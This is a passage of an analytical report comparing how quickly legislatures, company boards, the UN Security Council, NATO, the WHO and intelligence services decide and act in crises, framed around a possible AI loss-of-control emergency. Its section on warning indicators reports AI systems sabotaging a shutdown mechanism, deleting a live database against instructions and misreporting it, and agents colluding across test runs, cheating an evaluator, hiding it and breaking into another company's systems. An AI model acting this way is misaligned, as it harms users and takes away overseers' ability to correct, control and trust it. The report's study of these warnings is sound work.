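The first money reached the banks on 28 October, 25 days after the law passed, when the Treasury bought $115 billion of shares in eight large banks. Congress had mostly debated a plan to buy troubled assets, but it had worded the law broadly enough for the Treasury to buy shares instead. Like the British Parliament in 2020, Congress saved time by leaving important choices to the executive, so part of the deliberation happened after the vote or outside the legislature.

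### What the fast decisions had in common

All of these legislatures could build on earlier work. The South Korean constitution already set out what the Assembly could demand, British officials had an old draft, and the US Treasury had its April plan. Preparation alone was not enough, however, since the American bill failed at its first vote even though its text was ready.

A yes-or-no question also helps legislatures decide quickly, but it isn't essential. South Korean legislators voted on a single demand, while the British Parliament passed 102 clauses in less than a week.

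Agreement about the threat probably mattered most to how fast these legislatures acted. Nobody in the South Korean chamber voted to keep martial law, the British opposition accepted that the pandemic was an emergency, and the EU's urgent laws had wide support. In the United States, many members still doubted on 29 September that a rescue was necessary, or that this was the right one, and the bill failed. If so, much of the time legislatures seem to spend deciding is time members take to accept that there is a threat. The evidence is thin, however, because legislatures tend to use their fast procedures only when they already agree.

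Legislators who all believe that AI systems are out of control and want to act could still disagree about whether to shut down data centres, and whose. South Korea's National Assembly didn't face that problem because it had only one remedy to vote on.

### Company boards

Boards are much smaller than legislatures, but they meet less often. The boards of large American companies typically meet about eight times a year, or once every six or seven weeks. A problem that arises at a random time and is left for the next scheduled meeting waits about 23 days on average. In an emergency, the directors can usually hold a special meeting by phone within a day or two. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, they can also act without a meeting if every director consents in writing, so any one director can block this.

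Very few systematic studies seem to have measured how long boards take to respond to a crisis. Researchers have mostly studied how often boards meet or dismiss chief executives. Nikos Vafeas, an accounting researcher, examined 307 American companies in the early 1990s and found that their boards met more often after a fall in the share price. This suggests that boards react to bad news, but annual meeting counts can't show whether they reacted within days or months. Boards rarely publish their minutes, so most of the evidence comes from failures that led to an investigation or a lawsuit.

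#### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. The board had six members, including Altman, and four of them made the decision. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that two senior executives had brought the board serious complaints about him in October. The discussions therefore took weeks, although the announcement surprised almost everyone.

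Altman's dismissal from OpenAI took effect at once and lasted less than five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had only a few minutes' warning. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a mostly new board.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. It found that the old board had the right to dismiss Altman, but did so on a shortened timetable, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or giving him a chance to respond.

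Altman's dismissal formally needed only four people to agree, but the staff and Microsoft could make the decision unworkable, and they did so afterwards. The board saved time by not consulting them, but its decision did not last. Consulting them first might have failed too, since Altman would probably have found out and organised his defence. A board that wanted to shut down a dangerous AI system might have the same problem, because it would need engineers to carry out the order.

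#### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for many technology companies, and most of these deposits were far above the deposit insurance limit. After the markets closed on Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise new capital. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on Thursday, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion on Friday, which together made up more than 80 per cent of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning, less than two days after the announcement.

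Earlier bank runs were much slower than the one on Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, compared that run with the one on Washington Mutual in 2008, when customers withdrew about $19 billion over 16 days. Silicon Valley Bank's customers could move money from their phones, and many knew one another or had the same investors. Each could act alone, without a common plan or a vote, and had good reason to do so before the others.

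The bank's managers had to raise cash through other institutions, which took longer. They tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve, but they had not tested this form of borrowing in 2022, had pledged too little collateral in advance, and could not move more in time. The supervisors had been slow for much longer. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

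The authorities moved quickly once the bank had closed. To protect the uninsured depositors, they needed approval from two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, two-thirds of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the treasury secretary, who had to consult the president. All had agreed by Sunday evening, and customers could use their money again on Monday morning. The closure came too late to save the bank, but it made this response possible by stopping the run while officials argued about the remedy over the weekend.

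### The recorded times compared

The decision and effect columns both count from the start of the clock.

| Case | Clock starts | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law agreed at first reading, 2019–2024 | Commission's proposal | 17 months on average | Varies by law |
| EU law under the urgent procedure, 2019–2024 | Commission's proposal | 1.7 months on average | Varies by law |
| UK Online Safety Act | Bill introduced, 17 March 2022 | 19 months | 36 months (first duties on illegal content) |
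| South Korean vote on martial law | Declaration, 3 December 2024 | 2 hours 36 minutes | 6 hours 38 minutes |
| UK Coronavirus Act | Bill introduced, 19 March 2020 | 6 days | 6 days for some powers, later for others |
| US bank rescue | Treasury's draft, 20 September 2008 | 13 days, after a rejection on day 9 | 38 days (first money to banks) |
| Altman's return to OpenAI | Dismissal, 17 November 2023 | Between 4 and 5 days | 12 days (formally back in office) |
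| Guarantee for Silicon Valley Bank's depositors | Bank announces its loss, 8 March 2023 | 4 days | 5 days |

Apart from the EU averages, these cases are not a representative sample. People remember the South Korean vote because it was fast and dramatic, and nobody keeps a list of the emergencies in which a legislature meant to act and never did. The cases show that legislatures and boards can sometimes decide within hours or days, but not how often they do, so an average of them would be meaningless.

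The starting points also make the institutions look faster than they were. The American rescue took 13 days from the Treasury's draft, but signs of trouble had appeared by 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage investments. Congress passed the law almost 14 months after that. Some of that time was reasonable, since few people in August 2007 could have known how bad the crisis would become. The South Korean vote is the only crisis decision in the table that clearly came within hours of the first detectable sign.

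## Decision times of the Security Council, NATO and the WHO

If an AI coalition copied itself onto computers in a dozen countries, no single parliament could order all the shutdowns. Governments would have to act together, probably through existing international bodies. The United Nations Security Council, the military alliance NATO and the World Health Organization (WHO) have handled emergencies for decades, and their records show how long they took to decide.

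### Getting onto the Security Council's agenda

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise military force, but it first has to put a conflict on its agenda by discussing it at a formal meeting.

*Civil conflict and agenda-setting speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) measures how long civil conflicts wait for their first Security Council meeting. It covers 276 episodes of conflict since 1990 and counts the days from when each became active, defined as killing at least 25 people a year. It uses survival analysis, which estimates the chance that a conflict still waiting will reach the agenda at any given moment, and also uses data from conflicts that never reached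 it.

Just under 30 per cent of the conflict episodes reached the Security Council's agenda. This took just over three years on average, but the Council took up many conflicts immediately and others only after more than 27 years. In 2011 it met on Libya six days after the uprising there became an armed conflict. The war in Uganda reached the agenda only in 2006, more than ten years after it began.

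The true average is longer, because Binder and Golub counted conflicts still waiting when their data ended as if they had reached the agenda at that point. Some of the delay may have been reasonable, though, since the Council can have good reason to leave a small rebellion to the country concerned. When Binder and Golub left out conflicts that never grew into full-scale wars, most of their results stayed the same or became stronger.

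Any nine of the Security Council's fifteen members can add a conflict to its agenda, and no member can veto this. In 2006 the Council discussed Myanmar even though China and Russia had voted against doing so. A resolution also needs nine votes, but any permanent member can block it by voting no.

Permanent members nevertheless seem to slow the Council down before they can use their vetoes. A conflict is 80 per cent less likely to reach the agenda at any given moment if the country at war borders a permanent member, and about 70 per cent less likely if the country is allied with two or more. An alliance with only one has no measurable effect for the first six months, then lowers the chance by 63 per cent. Binder and Golub conclude that permanent members try to keep the UN out of their spheres of influence.

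Elected members also influence the agenda, partly because a proposal needs nine votes, at least four of which must come from them. When four or more are allied with the country at war, the chance that the conflict reaches the agenda roughly triples, perhaps because they want other states to share the burden of ending it. Wider disagreement among the elected members, which Binder and Golub estimated from votes in the General Assembly, lowers the chance by about 35 per cent. Disagreement among the permanent members has a large effect in the first weeks, but the effect generally fades. Conflicts with more civilian deaths reach the agenda sooner, though this effect is smaller than the delay caused by members' interests.

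The finding about interests is less certain than the one about waiting times. *Where do Peacekeepers go?* (Kroeker, 2023) found no clear effect of members' interests on whether the Council first discussed a conflict in a given year. The study did not control for disagreement among members, which might explain the different result, and its yearly data would miss a delay of a few weeks.

If Binder and Golub are right, the Council may be slow to take up an AI emergency. Many leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a system that escaped from one of them would probably involve a permanent member from the start. The Council might still move quickly if that government felt as threatened as everyone else.

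### From the agenda to a resolution

The Council condemned the violence in Libya on 22 February 2011, a week after the first large protests, and imposed sanctions four days later. On 17 March it authorised military force to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including China and Russia. French, British and American forces attacked two days later.

Syria's government also used its army against protesters that spring. The Council first discussed Syria on 27 April 2011, but it took almost a year to authorise even a mission of unarmed observers. In the meantime, Russia and China vetoed two resolutions.

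To explain such differences, Whidden (2025) argues in *The Politics of Peace Enforcement* that the Council almost always waits to authorise coercive measures against mass atrocities until more than 1,000 people have died, UN officials have described the violence as atrocity crimes, and a regional organisation has requested or endorsed intervention. Even then, it does not act against a government that has an ally among the permanent members. It has authorised such measures in only eight cases since 2005. In Libya, the Council authorised force on 17 March 2011, five days after the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone, whereas Syria's government was protected by Russia, a permanent member.

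On this account, the Council spends much of its time waiting for others to speak first and until a lot of harm has been done. By then, much of the time to act may have passed.

Peacekeeping missions usually need less agreement than coercion, but they still take a long time to authorise. Kroeker examined ten conflicts that eventually got a mission and found that authorisation came an average of 25.5 months after the first formal discussion. Two very slow cases raised that average, and the median was about 11 months. The Security Council took less than a month for Abyei, an area claimed by both Sudan and South Sudan, and eight years for Burundi. These figures exclude 20 of the 42 conflicts that reached the Council's agenda, because it never agreed on a mission for them.

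Kroeker also tested whether better deliberation made the Council slower and found mixed evidence. Authorisation took longer when Council members and outside speakers spoke about equally often, but the variety of arguments hardly differed between cases. The Council authorised missions to Guinea-Bissau and Côte d'Ivoire in about six weeks each, and Kroeker found no substantive public speeches about either beforehand. Members presumably argued in private, so the public record is a poor guide to how much they deliberated.

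### Mali, from the agenda to troops on the ground

A rebellion began in northern Mali in January 2012, and soldiers overthrew the president in March. The Security Council first discussed the crisis on 26 March. It authorised an African-led military force on 20 December, almost nine months later, and planners did not expect the force to be ready before September 2013.

On 10 January 2013, before the African force had arrived, Islamist fighters captured the town of Konna and seemed ready to move south. Mali's interim president asked France for help, and French forces attacked the next day. France already had troops and aircraft in the region, and its president can send them into action without asking parliament first. African soldiers began to arrive about a week later, months ahead of schedule.

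In April 2013 the Council created a UN mission to replace the African force in Mali. The mission absorbed 6,161 soldiers already there, which gave it 55 per cent of its authorised strength at once. *Slow Progress on UN Rapid Deployment* (Coleman, Lundgren and Oksamytna, 2021) reports that it was still at about half strength seven months later. France's defence minister blamed the mission's absence from the north for a wave of attacks there. By 2016 the mission was using more than 80 per cent of its military capacity to protect itself.

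### Why peacekeepers arrive late

The UN has no army, so after the Security Council authorises a mission, the UN has to ask governments for troops. *Only as fast as its troop contributors* (Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman, 2021) measured how long the troops took to arrive in 28 missions between 1991 and 2015. The median time from authorisation to deployment ranged from one month in Somalia to more than a year in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

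Some of the delay comes from a second round of decisions in national capitals. Lundgren and colleagues estimate that a requirement for parliamentary approval raises a country's median deployment time from four months to six. Norway's government can send troops on its own authority and took four months on average, while Sweden's usually needs a parliamentary vote and took over a year. Countries also sent troops faster if they hosted refugees from the conflict, or if they spent so little on each soldier that the UN's payments were attractive. Military strength sped up deployment only in the first months.

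The UN has tried to save time by asking governments to promise troops in advance. In May 1994, when the Council enlarged its mission in Rwanda during the genocide, 19 governments had troops on standby for the UN, but none agreed to send any. Under the current system, some countries commit to deploying units within 60 days of a request. According to the UN, eleven units have deployed this way since the system began in 2015.

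Even a quick start doesn't mean that the rest of a force will follow quickly. Coleman and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between the time missions took to reach a quarter of their authorised strength and the further time they took to reach three-quarters. Missions of the 2010s reached a quarter sooner than earlier missions but reached three-quarters later. Large deployments can still be fast, as in 1960, when the UN got 14,000 peacekeepers to the Congo in five weeks.

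### Consensus in NATO

NATO has 32 members and never votes. Members consult until they reach a decision that all of them can accept, so any member can block a decision. NATO says this is usually quick because members talk constantly and know one another's positions.

NATO treats silence as agreement so that it doesn't have to wait for slow replies. *To Protect the Pledge* explains that under this "silence procedure", a proposal passes unless a member objects within a set time, so a government with doubts can let a decision through without endorsing it.

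A member that really objects can still block a decision under the silence procedure. In February 2003, with an American invasion of Iraq approaching, the United States asked NATO to start planning the defence of Turkey, which borders Iraq. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), France, Germany and Belgium thought that agreeing would treat Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as proven and create a pretext for war. They broke the silence with a formal letter. NATO then moved the question to its Defence Planning Committee, on which France had no seat. Germany and Belgium dropped their objections there, and the committee approved the planning six days after the letter.

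### NATO after 11 September 2001

NATO made a much faster decision after the terrorist attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001. Within about a day, on 12 September, the allies invoked Article 5 of its founding treaty for the first time. Article 5 commits them to treat an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all.

Edgar Buckley, then a senior NATO official, was chairing a meeting on September 11, 2001, when a colleague passed him a note about the first plane (Buckley 2006). Officials began drafting at once. George Robertson, then NATO's secretary general, recalls in an Atlantic Council account that Buckley and others were already working out what to do during the first emergency meeting. Every delegation there wanted the strongest possible response.

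Nineteen governments still had to agree. In the Foreign Service Journal (2024), the American ambassador describes Robertson asking the ambassadors one by one. Most agreed immediately, but some had no instructions from home and did not expect any until the next morning, and Denmark's government had to consult its parliament.

The allies agreed so quickly partly because they left open the hardest question, which was whether the attack had come from abroad. According to the statement quoted by NATO (2001), Article 5 would apply "if it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad". The United States confirmed that it was on 2 October, three weeks after the attacks (NATO Review). Article 5 also lets each ally choose what help to give, so invoking it did not commit any ally to a particular action.

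On 4 October, the allies agreed to eight specific measures that the United States had asked for. Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb) lists among them overflight rights, access to ports and airfields, and the use of NATO's standing naval forces and radar aircraft. On 8 October, NATO (2001) announced that five of those aircraft would go to the United States. Lindley-French, in *NATO redux*, dates the start of the operation to the next day.

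The statement took one day, the decision on specific measures 23 days and the first deployment 28 days. By then the United States had been bombing Afghanistan for two days. Kuzmanov (2006) notes in *Does NATO Have a Role in the Fight Against International Terrorism* that it had chosen to lead its own coalition rather than cede the initiative to NATO. NATO spent much of the 28 days waiting for American evidence and requests, so that time was not a delay in the usual sense.

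### Drones over Poland, September 2025

About 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down several of them within hours. The Dutch jets were already stationed in Poland, and allied radar and refuelling aircraft supported them. The pilots did not have to wait for 32 governments to agree, because NATO runs a permanent air defence system.

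Poland asked the same day for consultations under Article 4 of the treaty, which any member can do when it feels threatened. Members have used the article nine times since 1949, according to NATO. The ambassadors met on 10 September, and Mark Rutte, the secretary general, condemned Russia's behaviour and said that NATO was still assessing what had happened.

Two days later NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defences along its eastern border. Denmark, France and Germany offered fighter jets, and Denmark also offered a frigate. Britain joined on 15 September, and its jets flew their first patrol over Poland on the night of 19 September.

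NATO thus shot down drones within hours, before it had made a political decision. It issued a statement within a day, made the decision within three days and was still adding aircraft after ten. Governments also did not need to settle whether Russia had sent the drones into Poland on purpose, which President Donald Trump publicly questioned, because stronger air defences made sense either way.

### How the WHO declares an emergency

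The WHO's International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, give a government 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak and then 24 hours to report it if it could matter internationally. The WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" if the event is extraordinary, could spread to other countries and may need a coordinated response.

The WHO's director-general consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts, but decides alone whether to declare an emergency. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox although nine of the committee's members opposed it and six supported it. Because one person decides, the WHO ought to be much faster than the Security Council or NATO.

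The WHO took 138 days to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa after publicly reporting the outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. By the time Margaret Chan, then the director-general, made the declaration on 8 August, more than 900 people had died in four countries. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents showing that officials had discussed a declaration in June. They worried that it could anger the affected countries, damage their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca.

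The WHO moved faster over COVID-19. Its office in China picked up a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but was split on whether to support declaring an international public health emergency, and Director-General Tedros did not declare one. The committee met again on 30 January and supported a declaration. Tedros declared the emergency that day, 30 days after the first report. At that point, fewer than 100 of the nearly 8,000 confirmed cases were outside China.

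The WHO's quicker declaration for the new coronavirus is weak evidence that it had learned from 2014. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018, the WHO took almost a year to declare an emergency, and its committee advised against one three times. The new coronavirus was also spreading much faster than Ebola, which made the case for an emergency easier to accept.

The declaration of January 2020 did little to speed up governments' responses. It allowed the director-general to issue recommendations, but governments were free to ignore them. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for the WHO concluded that the declaration could have come a week earlier. The panel was more critical of the many governments that then waited through February to see what would happen. Many took strong measures only in March, around the time Tedros first called the outbreak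 a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning under the regulations.

In June 2024, WHO member states amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". It covers a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The amendments also commit countries to cooperate more on funding and access to medical products. They took effect in September 2025 for most countries, but not for the United States, which rejected them.

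These changes may lead governments to take the gravest alarms more seriously, but they probably won't make the WHO raise them earlier. The director-general still decides after consulting a committee, and the recommendations are still not binding. Negotiators considered adding an alert for events that do not yet qualify as an emergency, but left it out. Such an alert might have helped in the spring of 2014.

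### What made some responses faster

| Case | Clock starts | Statement or declaration | Decision to act | First effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council on Libya | Protests, 15 February 2011 | 7 days | 11 days (sanctions), 30 days (force) | 32 days (air strikes) |
| Security Council on Mali | Rebellion, 17 January 2012 | 10 weeks | 11 months | 12 months (African troops) |
| NATO after the 2001 attacks | 11 September 2001 | 1 day | 23 days | 28 days |
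| NATO on drones over Poland | Night of 9 September 2025 | Within a day | Within 3 days | Hours (jets on duty), 10 days (British jets) |
| WHO on Ebola | Public report, 23 March 2014 | 138 days | Left to governments | Varied by country |
| WHO on COVID-19 | First report, 31 December 2019 | 30 days | Left to governments | Varied by country |

Aligned interests seem to matter more than the voting rule. NATO required consensus in both September 2001 and February 2003, and largely the same governments took part. They agreed on Article 5 in a day because they all saw the same threat, but 17 months later they could not agree even to start planning Turkey's defence. The Security Council also voted on Libya and Syria under the same rules, with different results. Governments can sometimes get around a lack of agreement by arranging beforehand that a measure takes effect unless the Council votes to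 stop it, as they did for the return of UN sanctions on Iran.

The speed of execution depends most on having forces ready. The jets on duty in Poland and the French troops near Mali acted fastest, while the UN first had to find soldiers. The equivalent in an AI emergency might be engineers who already have the access and authority to isolate a data centre. If governments had to find such people after a resolution, they could lose weeks even if they had agreed within an hour.

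These bodies also tend to decide faster when they only have to declare something. NATO could invoke Article 5 in a day because each ally remained free to choose its own response. The Ebola declaration was an exception, probably because it would harm the countries it named. Chan could legally decide alone, but the WHO depended on those governments for access to patients and data, so their objections mattered even though they had no veto.

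## Warnings that were received but not believed

A government can have a warning for weeks without believing it, and this delay is often longer than the time it then needs to decide and act. Most research on this delay concerns surprise attacks, because official inquiries afterwards establish who knew what and when.

### Pearl Harbor and the theory of surprise

Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, at about 07:55 on 7 December 1941. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year, and on 27 November Washington had sent its Pacific commanders a war warning. General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, thought the main danger was sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together where they could be guarded more easily, which made them more vulnerable to bombing.

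Shortly before 07:00 that morning, the destroyer Ward reported that it had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, waited for confirmation because earlier submarine reports had turned out to be false. A few minutes after the Ward's report, two radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer they telephoned was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry.

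Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is still the usual starting point for explaining such failures. Wohlstetter called information that pointed to the coming attack "signals" and all other information "noise". In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu exactly where ships were moored in Pearl Harbor. The request's importance seems clear in hindsight, but Japanese agents were also watching ships in Manila, Panama and Seattle, and many more signs pointed to Southeast Asia, which Japan also attacked. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had plenty of evidence but could not tell beforehand which of it mattered.

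The political scientist Richard Betts put more of the blame on the people who receive warnings. In a 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable and in his book *Surprise Attack* (1982), he argued that leaders usually get some warning but doubt it or put off acting on it. The evidence nearly always allows an innocent explanation that fits what they already believe, such as an exercise or a bluff. Warnings also tend to arrive gradually, each only slightly worse than the last, so leaders have no obvious point at which to change their minds.

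Betts doubted that reforms would help much. If analysts report every worst case, they raise more false alarms and leaders stop listening. If an agency appoints someone to argue the opposite view, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual.

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compared intelligence failures with successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He found that general warnings about a dangerous enemy are common and rarely make leaders act. Leaders act when a warning is fairly precise about what will happen, where and when, and when they are already inclined to trust its source.

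Dahl counts the Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor, among the successes. Navy codebreakers in Hawaii suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant the island of Midway. They arranged for the base there to report in an uncoded radio message that its water plant had broken down, and a Japanese message soon mentioned that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz sent three aircraft carriers to wait for the Japanese fleet, and their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

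Pearl Harbor may have made Nimitz more willing to believe a warning, so this comparison cannot show how much the precision mattered. A leader who waits for a precise warning may also have very little time left to decide and act, because an attacker may not set the date until shortly before the attack.

### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 14:00 on 6 October 1973. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan had secretly warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army was in position to attack. Over the next ten days Israeli intelligence watched Egypt mass troops along the Suez Canal, and by 5 October it knew that the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria.

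Israeli military intelligence still rated war as unlikely that day. Its head, Eli Zeira, assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could hit Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis called this assumption "the concept". It was based partly on information from Ashraf Marwan, an aide to Egypt's President Anwar Sadat, and it had been correct until Sadat changed his mind in late 1972. Egypt was also holding a large exercise, which seemed to explain the troops, and it had called up reservists and sent them home some twenty times before.

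Israel's leaders accepted the warning at about 04:00 on 6 October, after Marwan told the head of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come that day. Meir approved a large mobilisation just after 09:00, after the defence minister and the chief of staff had argued over its size. The first reserve units reached the fighting that night.

Leaders took more than ten days after Hussein's warning to accept that an attack was coming. They then decided how to respond in about five hours, and the first part of the response took less than a day to carry out. The army's plans had assumed 48 hours' notice, but it got ten hours. The case fits Dahl's argument well, because one precise message convinced leaders after ten days of troop movements had failed to.

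### Israel in 2023

Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. According to The New York Times, Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, a document of about 40 pages that the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". Officers judged Hamas incapable of carrying it out. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise had closely followed the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

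On the night before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, its members switched on dozens of phones with Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, discussed this and other signs before dawn, according to the army's later inquiry. They thought an exercise more likely than an attack, partly because they had seen similar activity before and nothing had followed. They also feared that a visible alert would show Hamas what Israel could detect. They planned to discuss the signs again in the morning.

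It took more than a year for the warnings to be believed, counting from the plan, or several hours, counting from the SIM cards. Those last hours may have mattered most, because even a limited alert could have put soldiers at their posts. Once the attack began, nobody doubted it, but the army was slow to respond. Soldiers reached the village of Nir Oz only after the attackers had left, and the army needed about three days to regain control of the border area.

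Jericho Wall described in detail how Hamas would attack but gave no date. Officers can therefore receive a precise warning about the method and still think the attack is years away.

### Ukraine in 2021–22

By the autumn of 2021, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia was planning a large invasion of Ukraine. American officials briefed their allies in November, and on 3 December The Washington Post reported an estimate that up to 175,000 troops might take part. The United States later said Russia was preparing a fake video as a pretext for invading. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, 83 days after the newspaper's report.

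Britain largely agreed with the American assessment, but France and Germany doubted it. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much damage. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to escape overland.

The sceptics had good reasons to doubt that Russia would invade Ukraine. Russia had massed troops near the border in the spring of 2021 and then announced a withdrawal. American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. News reports gave 16 February 2022 as a likely date for the invasion, and that day passed without one. The French were also right that the war would be enormously expensive for Russia, but they wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin thought so too.

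Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic. That August, he told The Washington Post that warning Ukrainians openly would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. Some of what looked like disbelief may therefore have been a decision to keep quiet, which makes it hard to say when Ukraine's leaders accepted the threat.

The timing is clearer for Germany, which took about three months to accept the warnings. It had long refused to send weapons to Ukraine, and it reversed that policy on 26 February, two days after the invasion began.

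The American warnings were unusually detailed, but detail alone did not convince everyone. The United States could not reveal its sources, so its allies had to take some of the evidence on trust. This fits Dahl's second condition, that leaders must already be willing to listen.

### Why disbelief can be reasonable

Studies of surprise attacks mostly leave out the warnings that leaders were right to ignore. In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. The chief of staff put the army on alert anyway, at considerable expense, and no attack came. Because Zeira had been right in May, his judgment looked reliable that October.

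Serious threats are rare, which makes even a good alarm wrong most of the time. Suppose that 1 per cent of periods, say weeks, contain a real threat. The warning system catches 90 per cent of threats and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet weeks. Over 1,000 weeks the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No threat | 99 | 891 | 990 |
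| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms are true. As a formula,

P(threat | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 per cent. An official who hears the alarm and thinks there is probably no threat will be right eleven times out of twelve. The alarm is still useful, because it raises the probability of a threat from 1 per cent to 8, and that may be enough to justify cheap precautions.

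A second alarm from a separate system of the same quality would raise the probability to 45 per cent, and a third to 88 per cent. These figures hold only if the three systems' errors are independent, like those of the voters in Condorcet's theorem.

Making the system more sensitive does not necessarily make its alarms more believable. If it caught 99 per cent of threats but raised false alarms in 30 per cent of quiet weeks, only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be true. Betts saw this problem with reporting every worst case.

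Repeated false alarms lower belief further, even among careful and open-minded officials, because they make people doubt the system itself. Suppose officials begin 90 per cent sure that the system has the 10 per cent false-alarm rate, but think it might be a poor one that raises false alarms in half of all quiet weeks. They would then give an alarm about a 6 per cent chance of being true. After three false alarms in three weeks, they should be 93 per cent sure that the system is poor and give the next alarm only about a 2 per cent chance.

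An enemy can stage false alarms so that later warnings are not believed, as Egypt may have done with its repeated call-ups in 1973. Responding to an alarm is also expensive because mobilised reservists leave their jobs. A leader who has called them up for nothing will find it harder to call them up again.

Some alarms look false only because people responded to them. If an attacker sees the other side mobilise and postpones the attack, the defenders may never learn that the threat was real. Betts pointed out that this makes it hard to know how good a warning system is, even afterwards.

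### Indicators for loss of control

Intelligence agencies have long tried to spot threats early by agreeing on what to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology applies this method, called indications and warning, to loss of control over AI. An indicator is a behaviour that could signal progress towards a loss of control. An indication is documented evidence that an AI system has behaved that way, in a laboratory or in real use.

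The framework has seven indicators. Three involve misleading or exploiting people: scheming (secretly pursuing other goals while appearing obedient), deception, and manipulation of vulnerable users or operators. Two others are avoiding shutdown or correction, and acquiring resources without permission. The last two are competently pursuing a wrong goal learned in training, and a gradual decline in good behaviour while the system is in use.

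Researchers have already found indications of all seven. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage in later tests, but some models still did it. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the deletion was irreversible.

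On the institute's warning scale, indications that appear only in research or controlled tests count as level 1. The signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm, and three or more indicators in a single case.

The institute does not make clear how many of these signs are enough for level 4. It describes the database deletion as isolated and quickly contained, but counts deception, scheming and self-preservation in that case. The concealment and the lost data bring the case to three of the four signs. If three are enough, an accident at one company would have raised the scale to its second-highest level.

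The scale is also hard to apply to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents communicated between test runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. All this began in OpenAI's internal tests, which suggests level 1, but the agents also broke into another company's live systems and concealed what they did, which suggests level 4. Officials could therefore cite the scale to justify either staying calm or raising the alarm.

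Nobody can yet calculate how often such alarms would be true. The institute acknowledges that there is no hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control, and it takes no position on the current level of risk. Its scale may still help officials by making them agree in advance on what would change their minds.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Coxon had decided to leave the industry, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, stayed at the company but put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for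 aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

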